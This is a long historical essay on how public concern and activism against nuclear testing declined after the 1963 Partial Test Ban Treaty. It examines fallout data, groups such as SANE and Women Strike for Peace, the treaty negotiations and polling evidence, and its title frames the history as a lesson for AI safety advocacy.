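# The decline of the anti-nuclear movement after the 1963 test ban, and what it suggests for AI safety advocacy

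## The campaign against fallout and the treaty of 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, is a 1963 agreement in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear test explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but remained free to test underground. The treaty followed almost a decade of protest, in which people in Japan, Britain, the United States and many other countries signed petitions, marched and lobbied against nuclear testing and often against nuclear weapons altogether. Most of that activity stopped within a few years of the signing, although testing continued. No movement of similar size appeared until the late 1970s.

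Some historians and former campaigners have concluded from this sequence that a partial agreement can relieve public worry while leaving most of the danger in place. If they are right, the lesson matters to AI safety advocates and to anyone else who campaigns against a large technological risk and may have to settle for part of what they asked for. Judging the claim requires knowing what people feared before 1963, what they demanded, and what they got.

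### Fallout and strontium-90

Fallout is radioactive material that a nuclear explosion throws into the air and that later settles on land, water and food. Large explosions push much of it into the stratosphere, and it gradually comes down in rain and snow, often thousands of miles from the test site.

Strontium-90, one ingredient of fallout, caused particular alarm because children absorbed it from milk. The Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and volunteers in St. Louis, described the process to local parents around 1960 in a booklet, *Baby Tooth Survey*. Strontium resembles calcium chemically, so it follows calcium from the soil into plants, from plants into cows' milk, and from milk into children's teeth and bones. Milk supplied about half the strontium-90 in the human diet. To measure how much children had absorbed, the committee asked families for baby teeth, and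 it collected 10,000 in a single month in the spring of 1960.

In *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, Rosenthal reported results from the Washington University dental school showing that strontium-90 in children's teeth rose in direct proportion to strontium-90 in commercial milk. Measured per gram of calcium, the level in the tooth was 0.63 times the level in milk for the incisors of bottle-fed infants and 0.77 times for their second molars. Strontium-90 has a half-life of 28 years, and the body replaces less than eight percent of it a year in the vertebrae and none in the teeth, so the crown of a tooth is a permanent record of the child's diet while it was forming. In St. Louis the level in milk rose from almost nothing before 1950 to a monthly peak of 38 picocuries per gram of calcium in June 1963. Children born in the city that year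 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950, according to the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*.

How much harm this did was far less certain, and still is. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted in 1957 that the tests already conducted would kill a million people early and leave 200,000 children with serious mental or physical defects, as the historian Lawrence Wittner recounts in Foreign Policy In Focus. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American bomb program, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) cites a 2001 government study that tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Rosenthal wrote in the early 1970s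 that the biological effects of the fallout levels then in milk were unknown. The campaigners therefore had good measurements of exposure but only rough guesses about injury, though the exposure alone was enough to alarm parents.

Most people first heard of fallout because of a test at Bikini atoll in the Pacific in March 1954. According to the U.S. Department of State's short history, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, American scientists expected their experimental hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of eight million tons of TNT. It yielded about fifteen million, and dangerous fallout spread far beyond the area they had estimated. It fell on the people of a nearby atoll and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, about 85 miles from the test site. Both groups suffered radiation sickness, and one fisherman died. Radioactive rain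 from a Soviet test fell on Japan, and in 1955 radioactive rain fell on Chicago. By 1959, according to Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the *Saturday Evening Post* was running a two-part feature titled "Fallout: The Silent Killer."

### The organizations

Organizing began in Japan, where a group of Tokyo housewives started a petition against hydrogen bombs after the *Lucky Dragon* came home. Tens of millions of people signed it, and in 1955 its organizers founded the Japan Council Against A and H Bombs, or Gensuikyo. The council demanded the abolition of nuclear weapons and help for the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and it held a world conference every August.

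The most important group in the United States was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE. Veteran peace activists conceived it in 1957 and recruited two cochairmen, Norman Cousins, editor of the magazine *Saturday Review*, and Clarence Pickett of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization. SANE worked through publicity and lobbying. It introduced itself to the public in November 1957 with a large newspaper advertisement that called on all countries to suspend testing immediately. Cousins wrote the advertisement, and 48 prominent Americans signed it. A later advertisement showed the pediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a small girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried." In May 1960 thousands came to a SANE rally in Madison Square Garden, and five thousand people marched from there to the United Nations.

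Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), which began in 1958, went beyond a test ban and called for Britain to give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did. Its best-known activity was the annual Easter march between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* puts attendance at the largest march as high as 150,000. American students founded the Student Peace Union in Chicago in 1959, and it drew hundreds of delegates to its national conventions over the next few years.

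Women Strike for Peace was the last of the groups to form and grew the fastest. *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson, 2021) describes how Dagmar Wilson called a small meeting at her Washington home in September 1961, just after the Soviet Union and the United States had resumed testing. Many who joined her were SANE members who had lost patience with its hierarchy and male leaders. They spread the word by telephone and chain letter, and on November 1 women in 60 cities stopped work for a day under the slogan "End the Arms Race—Not the Human Race." The usual figure of 50,000 strikers is the organizers' estimate, which the group's historian could not verify. The women later picketed, lobbied Congress, sent a delegation of 50 to the disarmament talks in Geneva, and called for boycotts of fresh milk. They kept no membership list, so that no congressional committee could demand it.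 When the House Un-American Activities Committee called 14 of them to testify in December 1962, supporters brought their children and gave the witnesses roses. Blanche Posner told the congressmen that mothers setting out breakfast saw strontium-90 and iodine-131 along with the Wheaties and milk.

These groups complained that tests were poisoning children and that the arms race might end in a war that killed everybody. The difference between these complaints matters for what happened after 1963. SANE argued in its first advertisement that a halt to testing would both stop the contamination and provide "a place to begin on the larger question of armaments control." Fallout was easier to get strangers to care about because it was already in their food. Governments could also resolve that complaint without giving up any weapons.

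American opinion moved toward the campaigners, partly because of their efforts. By late 1959, 77 percent of Americans wanted to continue the pause in testing then in effect. Boyer credits the campaign with strengthening opposition to tests, but adds that this opposition weakened whenever relations with the Soviet Union grew tense and recovered when they eased.

### From the moratorium to the Moscow talks

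Governments had been discussing a test ban since May 1955, when the Soviet Union included one in a general disarmament plan. Verification was the obstacle that lasted longest. Instruments can detect debris from an open-air explosion at a great distance, but distant observers may detect only a tremor from an explosion deep underground, and they could mistake it for an earthquake.

In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva to work out what a monitoring system could detect. They concluded that a network of about 170 control posts on land would detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of some doubtful tremors. The report was encouraging enough for the three nuclear powers to stop testing that autumn while they negotiated. Before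 the pause, they hurried through a last round of tests, which Hamblin (2013), in *Two faces of the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, counts as 72 American, 34 Soviet and five British explosions.

This moratorium held for almost three years. By the end of 1960, the negotiators had agreed on a preamble and seventeen articles (Jacobson and Stein, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, 1966). They made less progress on inspection. In January 1959 the Soviet Union asked for a veto over a long list of the control organization's decisions, and the Western powers refused to allow a veto over inspection visits. The Soviets later dropped the demand, and the two sides argued instead about how many visits there would be each year. A summit in Paris in May 1960 might have settled the number, but Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on May 1, which ended that chance. According to CNA's *Working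 with the Adversary* (2023), domestic pressure to resume testing and each side's wish to look better than the other in world opinion also hindered the talks.

On September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. The United States followed with underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests in the spring of 1962. The two countries exploded more than 200 weapons in those two years, including a 50-megaton Soviet bomb, the largest ever. Fallout in St. Louis milk peaked soon after.

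In October 1962, the two governments came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, which gave both leaders new reason to want an agreement. Cousins, a private citizen, carried some of the messages between them. According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, Pope John XXIII had asked Cousins to see the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about relations between the Vatican and the Kremlin. Cousins first visited President Kennedy in November and offered to take a message. Kennedy asked him to convince Khrushchev that his administration wanted peaceful relations and saw a test ban as a way toward them. Khrushchev met with Cousins for more than three hours in December, and five days later Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter solely about the test ban.

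A dispute over the number of inspections nearly wrecked the treaty. Khrushchev believed the Americans would accept two to four a year and had persuaded others in the Soviet leadership to allow two or three, so he felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy's officials had come down from 20 to between eight and ten, and that Kennedy himself was willing to consider six or even five. Cousins went back to see Khrushchev in April 1963. After they had talked for six hours, Khrushchev agreed to treat the quarrel as "an honest misunderstanding" and said that the next move was Kennedy's. Cousins urged Kennedy to respond with a speech and drafted one. On June 10, at American University in Washington, Kennedy called for a fresh look at the Cold War and announced new talks in Moscow.

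The two sides never closed the small gap between three inspections and five, which reflected a larger disagreement. President Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Khrushchev feared that, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." On the US side, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing in every environment.

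Leaving out underground tests removed the question of on-site inspections. In his June speech Kennedy was still seeking a comprehensive test ban, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. On July 2 Khrushchev proposed banning tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could monitor the other from its own territory. The United States had proposed much the same ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, without success. Talks opened in Moscow on July 15 and produced a text in ten days. The foreign ministers, Dean Rusk, Andrei Gromyko and Lord Home, signed it on August 5.

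Ratification required a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. Cousins planned the public campaign through the Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban and debated the physicist Edward Teller, the treaty's most prominent scientific critic, on television. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty in return for four military programs, called "safeguards." On September 24, 1963, the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on October 10.

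### What the treaty forbids and permits

Each party promises not to set off any nuclear explosion in the air, in space or under water, and not to help anyone else do so. The ban covers explosions for peaceful purposes too because, as the U.S. Department of State explains, outsiders could not easily tell them from weapon tests. A party may test underground as often as it likes and at any yield, as long as no radioactive debris appears outside its borders. The treaty has no expiry date. Amendments need the consent of all three original parties, which allowed the United States to block a 1991 attempt to turn the treaty into a comprehensive test ban. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the open air.

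The treaty does not limit how many nuclear weapons a country may build, what kind, or where it may put them. Senators worried that it might restrict the use of these weapons in war, and J. William Fulbright, who led the debate on the *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* for its supporters, assured them that it was "not a ban-the-bomb treaty." The preamble was more ambitious. The three governments declared there that they sought to end all test explosions "for all time" and would continue negotiating toward that goal, and they named general disarmament as their principal aim. This language supported a hopeful reading of the treaty, and according to Boyer, Americans welcomed it as the start of a process that would eventually free the world of the nuclear menace.

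### How much the movement contributed

Wittner regards the protest as a key cause of both the moratorium and the treaty, and officials' own words support him. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned Eisenhower that the "slight military gains" from more testing would be "outweighed by the political losses." Wittner writes in History News Network that Kennedy was "rattled" by the renewed protest of 1961 and put off atmospheric tests for eight months. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later said that the credit for persuading the president belonged to Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling, and "not to the arms controllers inside government." This is strong testimony because Wiesner was a firsthand witness, though he favored arms control himself.

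Other historians explain the treaty differently. The documents that Burr and Montford collected show that the administration was preoccupied with the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China, which was close to building a bomb. *John F. Kennedy and the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (Wenger and Gerber, 1999) emphasizes Kennedy's persistence from his first days in office. Francis Gavin, quoted by the Strauss Center (2013), says the treaty let the superpowers "signal to each other that they respected each other's status quo." Hamblin is the most skeptical about the campaigners' scientific case, arguing that governments that took fallout seriously as a health problem would hardly have saturated the atmosphere with it in 1962, when they already expected to negotiate an end to the tests.

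But Hamblin also grants that the same governments were "quite responsive to the political problem posed by the fallout controversy," and the campaigners had done much to create that problem. The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Worry about China was a reason to seek a comprehensive test ban, since a newcomer could develop weapons underground, and some of Kennedy's advisers doubted for this reason that a partial ban would do much good. A ban on open-air tests addressed the public's complaint about fallout far better, and it was the only option left once the two sides had failed to agree on inspection. The movement had almost no influence on Khrushchev, except perhaps through Cousins's visits, and it was his change of mind in the early summer of 1963 that made agreement possible. Most likely, protest made American and British leaders want some kind of ban, and the dispute over inspectors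 limited it to a partial one.

### The argument in four premises

The treaty took fallout from the superpowers' tests off the public agenda and left the arms race where it was. Wittner draws the consequence in Foreign Policy In Focus: once fallout was no longer a major worry, the popular pressure to stop testing, and so to choke off the arms race, declined. Boyer, too, begins his account of public apathy with the Senate vote. Spelled out, the argument that the treaty relieved the pressure without relieving the danger has four premises:

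1. Public concern and activism about nuclear weapons collapsed after the treaty.
2. The treaty was a substantial cause of that collapse.
3. The danger from nuclear weapons did not fall to match.
4. Continued public pressure would have reduced the danger further.

If all four are true, the treaty had a drawback that its supporters did not take into account. That would not mean they should have rejected it, because ending open-air testing was worth something in itself.

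Each premise could be false even if the other three are true. People may have stayed concerned after they stopped protesting, in which case "collapse" is too strong a word. The collapse may have been real but caused by something else, such as the Vietnam War, which drew in many of the same activists. People may have relaxed because nuclear war had in fact become less likely; Boyer himself allows that the thaw after Cuba gave the decline in fear "a certain rational basis." Or the public may have relaxed too soon without affecting the outcome, because governments would have built the same weapons despite larger protests. Polls and membership figures can show how far concern fell, and weapons counts and the record of crises give some evidence of the danger. The claim about continued pressure is the hardest to check, because it depends on how governments would have responded to protests that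 never took place.

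## How far concern and activism fell after 1963

In January 1964, three months after the Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect, Eugene Rabinowitch wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Americans had ended 1963 "in a changed mood." Peace movements had flourished a year earlier, but public attention had since gone elsewhere. Rabinowitch edited the magazine and had helped lead the postwar scientists' campaign for international control of atomic energy. Boyer, who quotes him, found the same complaint for more than a decade afterwards. In 1965 the Catholic journal *Commonweal* deplored the "lethargy" about nuclear weapons. A sociologist studying student attitudes concluded in 1973 that "the atom bomb is a dead issue," and in 1976 Norman Cousins wrote that hardly anyone still talked about nuclear stockpiles as the world's main problem.

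Most of these witnesses wanted the public to be more alarmed than it was, so their disappointment is weak evidence of how far concern had fallen. "Apathy," the word in Boyer's title, also covers several things that can change separately. Salience is how prominent an issue is in people's minds. Belief is what they think about it when asked, such as how likely a nuclear war is, what it would be like and what governments should do. Participation is what they do about it, such as joining a group, marching or writing to a senator. After 1963, salience and participation fell a long way in the United States, while belief changed much less.

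### Salience

Boyer cites polls in which the share of Americans who listed "War (especially nuclear war)" as the nation's most urgent problem fell from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent in 1965. The issue soon disappeared from the list.

The two percentages probably come from different survey questions. Boyer cites two books for them. One is *Hopes and Fears of the American People*, a 1971 study for which the polling firm Gallup collected the data, according to Time's *A Different Fourth*. The other is a compilation of Gallup's regular polls, which seems to be the source of the 1965 figure. The 1959 figure looks like a result from the surveys that the psychologist Hadley Cantril ran in 14 countries around 1960. World Database of Happiness' *Study Cantril (1965)* describes those surveys as asking an open-ended question about people's worries and fears for their country's future. Gallup regularly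 asked, "What do you think is the most important problem facing the country today?" Someone who fears a nuclear war ten years from now may still name unemployment in reply to Gallup's question.

Gallup's results from other years also make 64 percent look too high. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) reports that in November 1962, a few weeks after the two superpowers had nearly gone to war, 21 percent named the threat of war, the Cold War or atomic war in general, 3 percent named war with Russia, and 31 percent named Cuba. Those answers total 55 percent, and it is hard to believe that more people would have named war in 1959, a calmer year. Boyer's two figures are therefore not good evidence of a 48-point drop.

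Questions that Gallup repeated in much the same words are a better guide. Smith collected several:

| Gallup's question | Before the signing | After the signing |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem: share of answers naming international affairs | 59% (September 1960), 35% (June 1962), 72% (November 1962) | 28% (March 1964), 20% (June 1964), 56% (July 1965) |
| World war likely within five years | 53% (September 1961), 24% (April 1963) | 34% (June 1965) |
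| Peaceful settlement with Russia possible | 61% (December 1962), 48% (June 1963) | 44% (August 1963), 47% (early March 1964), 57% (November 1964) |

International affairs did become less prominent, dropping from between 42 and 63 percent of all answers in 1960 and 1961 to between 20 and 41 percent in 1964. But the share had also dropped temporarily to 35 percent in June 1962, when the United States was testing bombs in the open air. Part of the later decline came before the treaty could have had much effect, since the share of Americans who named Cuba had already fallen to 3 percent by September 1963, the month of the Senate vote. By February 1965, as the war in Vietnam grew, international affairs again made up more than half of all answers.

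Concern about nuclear war did not share in that recovery. Boyer reports that when Gallup asked Americans in 1969 to name the country's two or three biggest problems, 63 percent said Vietnam and 2 percent said the danger of nuclear war. Because respondents could name lesser worries too, 2 percent is very low. It is the best evidence that people had stopped thinking about the subject.

But concern before the treaty was less widespread than Boyer's account suggests. In January 1963 the National Opinion Research Center, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, showed people a list of eight issues. Twenty-four percent picked the danger of a world war as the most important, fewer than the 31 percent who picked communism in the United States. Around 1961 Gallup asked whether fears about nuclear war or fallout had affected people's outlook or plans, and 30 percent described a general dread.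 At the height of the campaign, then, nuclear war was a leading worry for perhaps a quarter to a third of Americans.

Writers, editors and pollsters lost interest too. According to Boyer, the number of articles about nuclear weapons in American periodicals rose sharply in 1954 and fell steeply after 1963, and science-fiction stories about nuclear war became scarcer at about the same time. In *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, Mueller (1979) counts about 200 times since 1944 that polling organizations asked Americans whether they expected a world war, only a few of them after 1963.

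Some people still talked about nuclear war in private. *Americans' Views on Civil Defense in the Cold War Context* (Nehnevajsa, 1966) reports a national survey from February and March 1966 in which about one in four people had discussed nuclear war in the previous two weeks, compared with 70 percent who had discussed Vietnam.

### Belief

On the evening of November 9, 1965, a power failure blacked out the northeastern United States, and many people assumed that a nuclear war had started. Boyer cites this as a sign that a latent fear of nuclear war remained. The surveys, though sparse, support this.

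The share of Americans who expected a world war was higher after the treaty than just before it. In April 1963, 24 percent thought one likely within five years, close to the lowest figure of the whole period, and by June 1965 34 percent did. The treaty also did not make people more hopeful about the Soviet Union, at least at first. The share who thought a peaceful settlement possible was 48 percent in June 1963 and 44 percent in mid-August, about two weeks after the signing. Boyer quotes David Lawrence of *United States News and World Report*, who wrote of "euphoria" in October 1963, but there is no sign of it in Smith's figures on this question.

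Nehnevajsa, a University of Pittsburgh sociologist who did the study for the US Office of Civil Defense, compared the 1966 survey with national surveys from the summers of 1963 and 1964. About as many Americans worried about a nuclear attack in 1966 as before. The share who expected the arms race to continue for some time grew from 1963 to 1964 and again by 1966. If the treaty had fooled the public into thinking the arms race was over, that share should have shrunk. The 1966 survey used less strict sampling than the earlier ones, but this could hardly have hidden a large drop in worry.

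Some beliefs did change between 1963 and 1966. Fewer people expected a major war to begin with a sudden Soviet attack, and more thought that such a war might start without nuclear weapons. Many now had China in mind as the enemy. Mueller cites a Gallup question about which country would be the greater threat to world peace by 1970. From 1961 to the end of 1964, the share choosing Russia fell from 49 to 20 percent, while the share choosing China rose from 32 to 59 percent.

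Expectations of another world war fell after 1963, but by much less than the number of articles or marches. In the spring of 1976, during the quietest years, 43 percent of Americans thought their country would fight in one within ten years. For the period up to 1963, leaving out the Korean War, Mueller's estimates for the same question are 51 percent among people with a college education and 57 percent among everyone else.

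*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies dating back to 1945 and found that ordinary Americans' beliefs about nuclear war had changed "remarkably little" in four decades. Most people considered it fairly unlikely and pictured it as complete destruction, mostly in abstract terms. They also wanted both sides to stop building weapons. In the early 1980s, 77 percent supported a mutual freeze, and Fiske says that such support had held firm since 1945. The one major change was that people became more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war. About 40 percent rated their own chances as poor in the 1950s, and about 70 percent did by the early 1980s.

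"Remarkably little" understates how much people's sense of how close a war was changed. The share of Americans who expected a world war within five years jumped from 19 percent in August 1959 to 53 percent in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis. Many of Fiske's comparisons are also between surveys from the early 1950s and the early 1980s, so they could miss a dip in between. The review's claim is better supported for what people thought a nuclear war would be like and whether they wanted the weapons limited.

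Belief can hold steady while salience collapses because people can give a pollster an opinion they may not have thought about for months. Salience depends on what brings the subject to mind without a pollster, such as a headline, a siren or a warning about milk. Surveys of the two can give very different results at the same time. In July 1954 Gallup found that 59 percent of Americans saw "much danger" of a world war. In a survey of 6,500 people directed by the sociologist Samuel Stouffer that same summer, only 8 percent were "worried most" about war and other world problems, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Not Many Worry About War*.

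Attention is also limited, so one subject can push out another. The National Opinion Research Center interviewed people in two Illinois communities in the spring of 1962 and again during and just after the missile crisis. The share who had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout in the past week rose from 28 to 65 percent, while the share who had thought about matters such as money and health fell. The Vietnam War could likewise have pushed nuclear war out of people's minds, even if they still believed the bombs were dangerous.

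Fiske compares the average American to a friend with cancer who has a one-in-three chance of dying from it. The friend understands the diagnosis and reports fear if asked, but seldom worries about it, joins no organization and goes on with normal life.

### Participation

Few people ever did anything about nuclear weapons. Even in the early 1980s, when more than three quarters of Americans favored a freeze, Fiske found that most of them did not join an antinuclear group, sign a petition or write to an official. In the Illinois study, only 11.5 percent of people changed anything in their lives because of the missile crisis, and about 4 percent did something for their own safety. A movement that depends on so small a minority can lose most of its strength without any change in majority opinion.

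Belief and participation did not match across countries either. *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* (Wittner, 1998) reports that in early 1963, supporters of abolishing nuclear weapons outnumbered opponents by 9 to 1 in Britain, 21 to 1 in West Germany, 48 to 1 in France and 96 to 1 in Italy. Britain had the smallest majority of the four, despite its famous Aldermaston marches.

In the United States, the lasting fall in organized anti-nuclear activity came fastest among students. The Student Peace Union had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 turned up in the spring of 1964, and the organization disbanded. Boyer's source for this figure is a letter from 1983, so the exact number may rely partly on memory. Students for Peace and Disarmament, founded at the University of Wisconsin in 1962 to oppose testing and the arms race, dropped the nuclear issue even sooner. Its students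 remained active but turned to another cause, organizing a rally against American involvement in Vietnam in the fall of 1963.

SANE survived but gave less attention to nuclear weapons, as its newsletter shows from 1965 on. When its executive board met in July 1966, disarmament, nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons shared item 9 on a long agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. The board agreed that the nuclear issues needed "continued attention and action" but gave Vietnam the main emphasis until the war ended. In 1969, by then much weaker, SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name. An agenda is a rougher measure than a membership count, but it suggests that SANE shifted its focus from nuclear weapons about two years after the students did. Change in Women Strike for Peace is even harder to measure because the group kept no membership list.

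Some antinuclear activity continued. In 1965 more than two thousand people attended the *Pacem in Terris* conference in New York, where Linus Pauling and other veterans of the test-ban campaign spoke. In 1969 protesters rallied against a government plan for anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), weapons meant to shoot down incoming missiles. Boyer describes considerable public attention to the ABM plan on one page but a debate that hardly went beyond specialists on the next. He may be describing different years, since Jerome Wiesner, the former White House science adviser, noticed "little public concern" about ABMs in 1967, before the rallies.

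### When the decline came in each country

Boyer's evidence, almost all of it American, shows the fall beginning within weeks of the Senate vote. Worldwide, however, the number of marchers was still rising. According to *The Nuclear Threat Ignored*, about 200,000 people joined 44 antinuclear marches in 13 countries in the spring of 1962. By Easter 1964, almost six months after the treaty took effect, half a million people were marching in 20 countries.

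The increase probably did not come from the seven new countries alone. If turnout in the original 13 had stayed the same, each new country would have needed about 43,000 marchers, nearly three times the 1962 average per country. But a worldwide total can hide a fall in any one country, including the United States or Britain. Turnout at annual marches may also lag behind changes in public mood, because organizing committees and regular marchers carry on for a while out of loyalty.

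Boyer and Wittner can both be right, since they mostly measure different things. A magazine editor can drop a subject in a week, but people who have marched every Easter since 1958 have friends in the movement and are in the habit of marching. Public attention would therefore probably fall before the number of marchers did, even within a single country.

In Britain, CND and similar groups "faded into insignificance during the mid-1960s," according to the peace researcher Nigel Young, whom Boyer quotes. This was after the American student groups collapsed and around the time SANE changed direction. The encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Protest Movements* reports that many American activists moved to the campaign against the Vietnam War after President Johnson escalated it in early 1965. The dates are vaguer for the other countries where people marched in 1964. Wittner writes that the campaign had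 run its course "within a few years" and, in the chapter's subtitle, places its disintegration in the late 1960s.

The decline was therefore sudden only in the United States, and there chiefly in the press and student groups, where it took less than a year. SANE and CND faded over two or three years, and the movement as a whole over perhaps five. By the end of the 1960s the decline was general, and protest on the old scale did not return until the late 1970s. If "collapse" can mean a fall over several years, it describes what happened to activism and, in the United States, to public attention, but not to people's beliefs. The treaty alone does not easily explain the uneven timing, because the superpowers' atmospheric tests ended on the same day for everyone, and the marches were still growing the following spring.

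## Which dangers the treaty reduced and which it left

The argument's third premise is that the danger from nuclear weapons fell less than public concern did after 1963. If the danger fell as much as concern did, people may have stopped protesting because they had less to fear. The danger is hard to judge as a whole because nuclear weapons threatened people in different ways. Tests spread fallout even without a war. The damage from a war would depend on the number and kind of weapons each side had, and the chance of a war depended on politics, accidents and perhaps the weapons themselves. Boyer makes a similar distinction when he writes that nuclear fear presumably responds both to the arsenals and to judgments about how likely governments are to use them.

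The table compares 1963, the year the Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect, with 1970 and 1980. The figures for radiation and test explosions come from *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, a review by the United Nations committee on the effects of radiation (UNSCEAR). The American warhead counts are official figures from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet Union did not publish such a series, so its figures are rounded from estimates that Western researchers commonly use.

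| Measure | 1963 | 1970 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average dose from fallout, worldwide (microsieverts a year) | 113 | 21.5 | 11.4 |
| Strontium-90 reaching the ground, worldwide (petabecquerels a year) | 108 | 12.4 | 1.5 |
| Strontium-90 already on the ground (becquerels per square meter) | 1,040 | 1,500 | 1,290 |
| US underground explosions | 45 | 60 | 14 |
| Soviet underground explosions | 0 | 21 | 43 |
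| US warheads | 28,133 | 26,008 | 24,104 |
| Soviet warheads (rough estimates) | 4,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 |

A sievert is a unit of radiation dose based on the dose's likely effect on health, and a microsievert is a millionth of a sievert. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, and a petabecquerel is a million billion becquerels.

### Harm from testing

The average annual dose from fallout peaked at 113 microsieverts in 1963. It fell to 45 by 1965 and to about 22 by 1970, a drop of four fifths from the peak. The amount of strontium-90 reaching the ground each year fell by almost nine tenths between 1963 and 1970.

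The treaty was only partly responsible for the drop in the radiation dose from fallout. The United States and the Soviet Union had already finished their last open-air tests by the end of 1962, and the dose peaked the following year because debris takes months or years to come down from the stratosphere. The moratorium that began in 1958 had brought a similar drop without a treaty, from 60 microsieverts in 1958 to 19 in 1960. But when the moratorium broke down, the dose jumped to 110 within two years. The treaty lasted, and neither superpower has tested in the open air since.

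Strontium-90 in food fell more slowly than strontium-90 in rain. UNSCEAR models strontium-90 in the diet as the sum of what settles on crops in the current year, what settled the year before (some of which people eat in stored food), and what plants take up through their roots from all the earlier years' fallout. Ending the tests cut fresh fallout quickly, but the deposit in the soil kept growing until about 1966 and was still larger in 1980 than in 1963. The average dose from strontium-90 in food therefore did not peak until 1964, at 6.6 microsieverts, and by 1970 it had fallen only by half. Since Rosenthal had found that strontium in children's teeth rises and falls with strontium in milk, teeth that formed in the late 1960s should have held less than those from around 1963, but far more than those from the early 1950s.

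For most people these doses were small. Natural sources give the average person about 2,400 microsieverts a year, according to *UNSCEAR 2000 sources of ionizing radiation*, so fallout added about 5 percent in its worst year. That added dose is roughly equal to one chest X-ray on the scale in the United Nations Environment Programme's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016). Strontium-90 in food, which had alarmed parents most, made up about a twentieth of the 1963 dose. Cesium-137 in food contributed about four times as much, and most of the rest came from radioactive material on the ground or in the air people breathed.

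A small added risk can still kill many people when three billion share it, and some people near the test sites received doses far above the world average. Fallout from the American test of March 1954 reached 245 people on Pacific atolls. The highest dose among them was 1.9 sieverts, nearly 17,000 times the world average for 1963. Underground tests released radioactive material into the environment only occasionally, so the treaty spared people living near the American, Soviet and British test sites most of this kind of exposure.

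France and China kept testing in the atmosphere after the treaty, France until 1974 and China until 1980, so it did not protect everyone from fallout. France exploded 50 devices in all, a few of them before the treaty, and China 22. Together these account for only about 7 percent of the explosive force of all atmospheric tests, too little to reverse the worldwide decline in radiation doses. But the tests raised doses in the Southern Hemisphere, where the average had fallen to 11.7 microsieverts in 1965 and rose to 13.6 in 1966, the year France began testing in the Pacific. A single French test in July 1974 gave the people of Tahiti an average of 800 microsieverts, seven times the worldwide dose at its peak.

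The treaty also did not cover the factories that made material for the bombs. The worst of them, at Chelyabinsk in the Urals, discharged radioactive waste into the Techa River between 1949 and 1956 and exposed 28,000 people downstream. UNSCEAR notes that such discharges were greatest in the early years, when governments were building up their arsenals, so this danger had also shrunk by the 1960s, for reasons unrelated to the test ban.

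People had good reason to worry less about fallout after 1963. Fallout fell, and within a few years it had fallen as much as they believed.

### Did the United States test more after the treaty?

Boyer states that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. Critics of the treaty often repeat this comparison, but the earlier period includes most of the testing moratorium, which lowered its count.

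The claim is still correct. UNSCEAR counts 112 American underground explosions from 1959 through 1963, and the roughly 40 open-air explosions of 1962 bring the total to about 150. From 1964 through 1968 there were 250, all underground. The moratorium explains only part of the difference, because the United States exploded only about 190 devices in the eight years before it began, from 1951 through 1958.

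American testing slowed somewhat from its peak just before the treaty but stayed at about twice the average rate of the 1950s, as the Joint Chiefs had wanted when they agreed to support the treaty. The United States averaged about 65 explosions a year from September 1961, when it resumed testing, to the end of 1963, and 50 a year over the next five years. The pace fell in the 1970s, to 28 explosions in 1971 and 14 in 1980.

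Boyer's claim would be wrong for the Soviet Union, which exploded about 135 devices in 1961 and 1962 but only 89 from 1964 through 1968. Soviet testing then grew to 55 explosions in 1978, while American testing shrank.

Other organizations give lower totals. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* counts just over 2,000 tests by all countries, 528 of them in the atmosphere, while UNSCEAR lists 2,419, with 543 in the atmosphere. For the United States, NTI's *Global nuclear testing 1945–2006* gives 1,030 tests, while UNSCEAR gives 1,127. The totals differ mainly because UNSCEAR counts every explosion separately, even when several devices were set off at once as a single test. A difference of about a tenth is too small to change the comparison of the two five-year periods.

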